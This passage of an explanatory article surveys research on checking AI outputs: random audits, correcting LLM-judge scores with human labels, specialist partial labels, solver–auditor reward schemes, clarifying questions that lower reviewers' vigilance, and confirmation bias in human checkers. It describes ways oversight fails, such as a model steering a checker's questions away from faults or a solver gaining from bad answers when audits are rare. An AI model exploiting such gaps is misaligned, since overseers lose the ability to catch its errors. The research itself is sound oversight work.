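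Checkers can also combine random checks with targeted ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses the case of a conference organiser checking a model's schedule for conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two sessions at once. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says to defend it.

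Questions about suspicious entries may find a conflict sooner, but the model's answers can steer those questions away from it. The organiser can still guarantee a minimum chance of detection by fixing in advance the probability λ that a round uses a random check. If there are J requirements, each round then exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least λ/J, or 1 in 80 for 40 requirements and λ = 1/2. This guarantee covers only the requirements on the organiser's list. If two speakers refuse to share a stage and nobody wrote this down, no random check will reveal the problem. The manager's audit is less rigorous but more open-ended, because someone who reads a whole reply may notice a problem that isn't on any list.

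### Correcting many judgments with a few labels

Audit labels can also show how far off a judge's scores are on average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies a method called prediction-powered inference, in which a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0:

corrected score = judge's average over many outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labelled outputs

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 replies. The manager labels a random sample of 200 and passes 160, whereas the judge passed 182 of the same replies. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 11 percentage points too high, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 79%. This corrects the average but does not identify which of the other replies are bad.

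Without such a correction, even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might be right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong about the other 20. Two newer models also get those 80 right, but one answers 5 of the remaining 20 correctly and the other answers 10. On those 20 questions, the judge marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so the weaker model scores 95 and the better one scores 90.

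The correction saves labels when the judge's verdicts closely follow the human ones, because the difference between them then varies little and a small sample can measure it. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the human labels can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. The researchers prove that no other unbiased method can do better, as long as it uses only the verdicts and labels and does not model the prompts themselves.

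When a policy is strong, a judge can agree with people very often and still have a low correlation with them. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time. The three judges below all agree with people on 90% of its answers.

| Judge's behaviour | Human labels needed to match 1,000 labels without a judge |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 1,000 |
| Wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects | 802 |
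| Catches every wrong answer, but rejects an equal number of right ones | 556 |

The judge that accepts everything doesn't help, despite its high agreement rate. Even the most useful of the three judges makes as many mistakes as the policy does, and people have to measure those mistakes. In general, if a judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the policy is correct, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

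The measured savings were usually smaller. The researchers calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a set of labels was as useful as one twice its size only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when the policy was stronger than the judge.

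The limit rises if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could raise the maximum factor from two to four. But the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts save nothing in the manager's audit, because every audited reply has already passed and so has the same verdict.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no single person can supply the correct label. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgments to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

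Each of K options has its own specialist. For every question, the procedure picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let q be the share of these questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Then

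accuracy = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

For example, if a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, the specialist rules out the model's answer on a third of the remaining 30%. The model therefore picks a ruled-out option on 10% of all questions, so q is 90%. The formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which is the model's accuracy, and nobody had to know the right answers.

Partial judgments carry less information than ordinary labels, so it takes more of them to reach the same precision. If A is the model's accuracy, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A partial judgments to replace one ordinary label. That is about 3.9 in the example, but 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. Estimating accuracy from q also magnifies any error in q. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point becomes 15 points in the estimated accuracy.

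On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, estimates were typically off by 2.4 points with 300 ordinary labels and by 8.0 points with 300 partial ones. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number of partial ones reduced the error to 1.8 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between automatically designed systems of AI agents, and the chosen systems did better than ones people had designed. But the researchers generated the partial labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments do not show how often specialists would be wrong or unsure.

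A shop could divide the work similarly. The returns manager might reject a reply that promises money, and a lawyer might reject one that misstates the customer's rights. Their objections would be useful labels, but the accuracy formula would not apply, because several replies may be acceptable and one reply may break several rules. A requirement that nobody is responsible for would also go unchecked.

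### Letting a model decide what to escalate

A model can screen outputs and send only the doubtful ones to an outside reviewer. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a scheme in which a solver model answers and an auditor model decides whether to escalate the answer to a more thorough procedure. They train both models, and the auditor's rewards affect how much it checks.

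Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 5 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each audit. If g is the share of good answers, the auditor gains an average of 10(1 − g) − 5g − 1 = 9 − 15g points per audit, which is positive only while fewer than 60% of answers are good. Suppose the solver gains 2 points from a bad answer and loses 10 if the auditor catches it. The solver then gains on average from bad answers as long as the auditor checks less than 20% of the time.

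The incentives balance when 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 20% of them. Doubling the solver's penalty lowers the checking rate at this balance point to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues show that training does not generally settle at the balance point. They therefore use a controller that changes both models' rewards during training, based on which of eight sets of rewards has recently produced the best results.

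They tested this on programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, using software tests to check which programs were right. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, 56.8% of the results were wrong programs, compared with 84% after training with a fixed reward for correctness. The improved model also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

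Screening saves the reviewer's time, but an auditor without the shop's terms has no basis for escalating the promised refunds. The shop could therefore also send the manager a fixed share of replies, chosen at random. The manager would keep finding such cases in that sample even if training had taught the auditor that checking isn't rewarded.

### Asking the person served

A system can also ask for the missing information before it answers. In the Pell Grant example, the judge trained on pooled labels favoured other content, which was worth 0.8 on average. If the chatbot asks about family income and gives each student the more useful paragraph, the average rises to 2.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), less whatever trouble the question causes. This requires only one answer from each student, whereas a judge built for an individual student needs a record of that student's choices.

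The question has to go to someone who knows the answer. A customer can say whether the box is open, but a question about what the shop allows has to go to the shop. Models also differ in how much they ask. In an experiment with plans that did not match a person's goals, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) found that a Mistral model asked six questions on average, a Qwen model four and a Gemma model two. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the person's goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's questions were only to clarify what the goals were.

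Answering a model's clarifying questions may make people less careful when they review its responses. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with a language model that either did or did not ask clarifying questions. Some of the model's responses broke an explicitly stated constraint but respected the preferences people gave in their answers. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

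People were more likely to miss a violation if it concerned the part of the decision that the questions had covered. A student who has just told a chatbot about family income may likewise assume that its advice on grants is right. So if users are more satisfied after the chatbot asks a question, that is weak evidence that its answer was better. If the system trains on their ratings, it could learn from people who checked its answers less.

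### Feedback after the outcome

The customer with the opened headphones will probably rate the promise of a refund highly when he reads it, and poorly after the staff turn him away. Feedback given after the outcome contains information that the first rating lacked. But it arrives late, and here the customer has to make a wasted trip before he can give it.

*RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome to avoid the delay. A real or simulated user acts on the model's advice, for example by buying a product. Another model then simulates what happens, such as whether the product meets the user's needs. The evaluator, a person or a language model, gives feedback based on both the conversation and the simulated result. The evaluator no longer has to predict the outcome, and errors in that prediction can make immediate feedback wrong. The researchers trained chatbots to give advice using each kind of feedback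 and compared them.

The simulation can draw on the seller's description when it models a product, but for the headphones it would have to know what the shop allows. If it lacks the shop's terms and assumes that staff honour every promise, the simulated customer leaves with his money and the reply gets a high rating again. A real outcome has the advantage of depending on the shop's actual decision. Even then, a kind employee might make an exception, and the judge would learn from the feedback that such promises are safe.

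### How well people check

All these methods depend on people noticing what is wrong, and people may find it hard to assess a model's answer independently once they know it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

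In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand made no overall difference. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but that analysis was unplanned.

In the other study, 106 people answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. The pattern also appeared among people who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half the participants had a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its work. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

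A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result suggests that an auditor could take the easy precaution of recording a verdict on each reply before learning what the judges decided. The sample should then include some rejected replies, because an auditor who sees only accepted ones already knows the judges' verdict.

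Checkers can also make mistakes while checking. Zhang and colleagues include the probability of such mistakes in their guarantee. In one example, a person checks whether a model has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers) correctly. The person could redo the whole multiplication, but the researchers assume that a person does this without error only 93.8% of the time. A wrong product could then get through 6.2% of the time, which is above their 5% target.

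The person could instead do five shorter checks, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person does each check correctly about 99% of the time, a wrong product gets through at most 3.3% of the time, and a right one passes at least 91% of the time. At 95% reliability, the limit for wrong products rises slightly, to 4%, but the guarantee for right ones falls to 74%, because each additional check gives a right product another chance to fail.

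These reliabilities are assumptions, and halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication would make that method meet both targets too. No people took part in the study, and its simulations used a second language model as the checker. Whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the pair of models. The theory also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes many questions about what someone would want.

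The shop can measure how reliable its checkers are by planting known violations in the audit, much as contractors inserted bugs to test CriticGPT. If a checker finds 12 of 20 planted violations, the recognition rate is about 60%, and the chance of finding a real violation in 100 random replies falls from 87% to about 70%. The true chance may be even lower for an intent nobody has recorded, because the shop can plant only the kinds of violation it already knows about.
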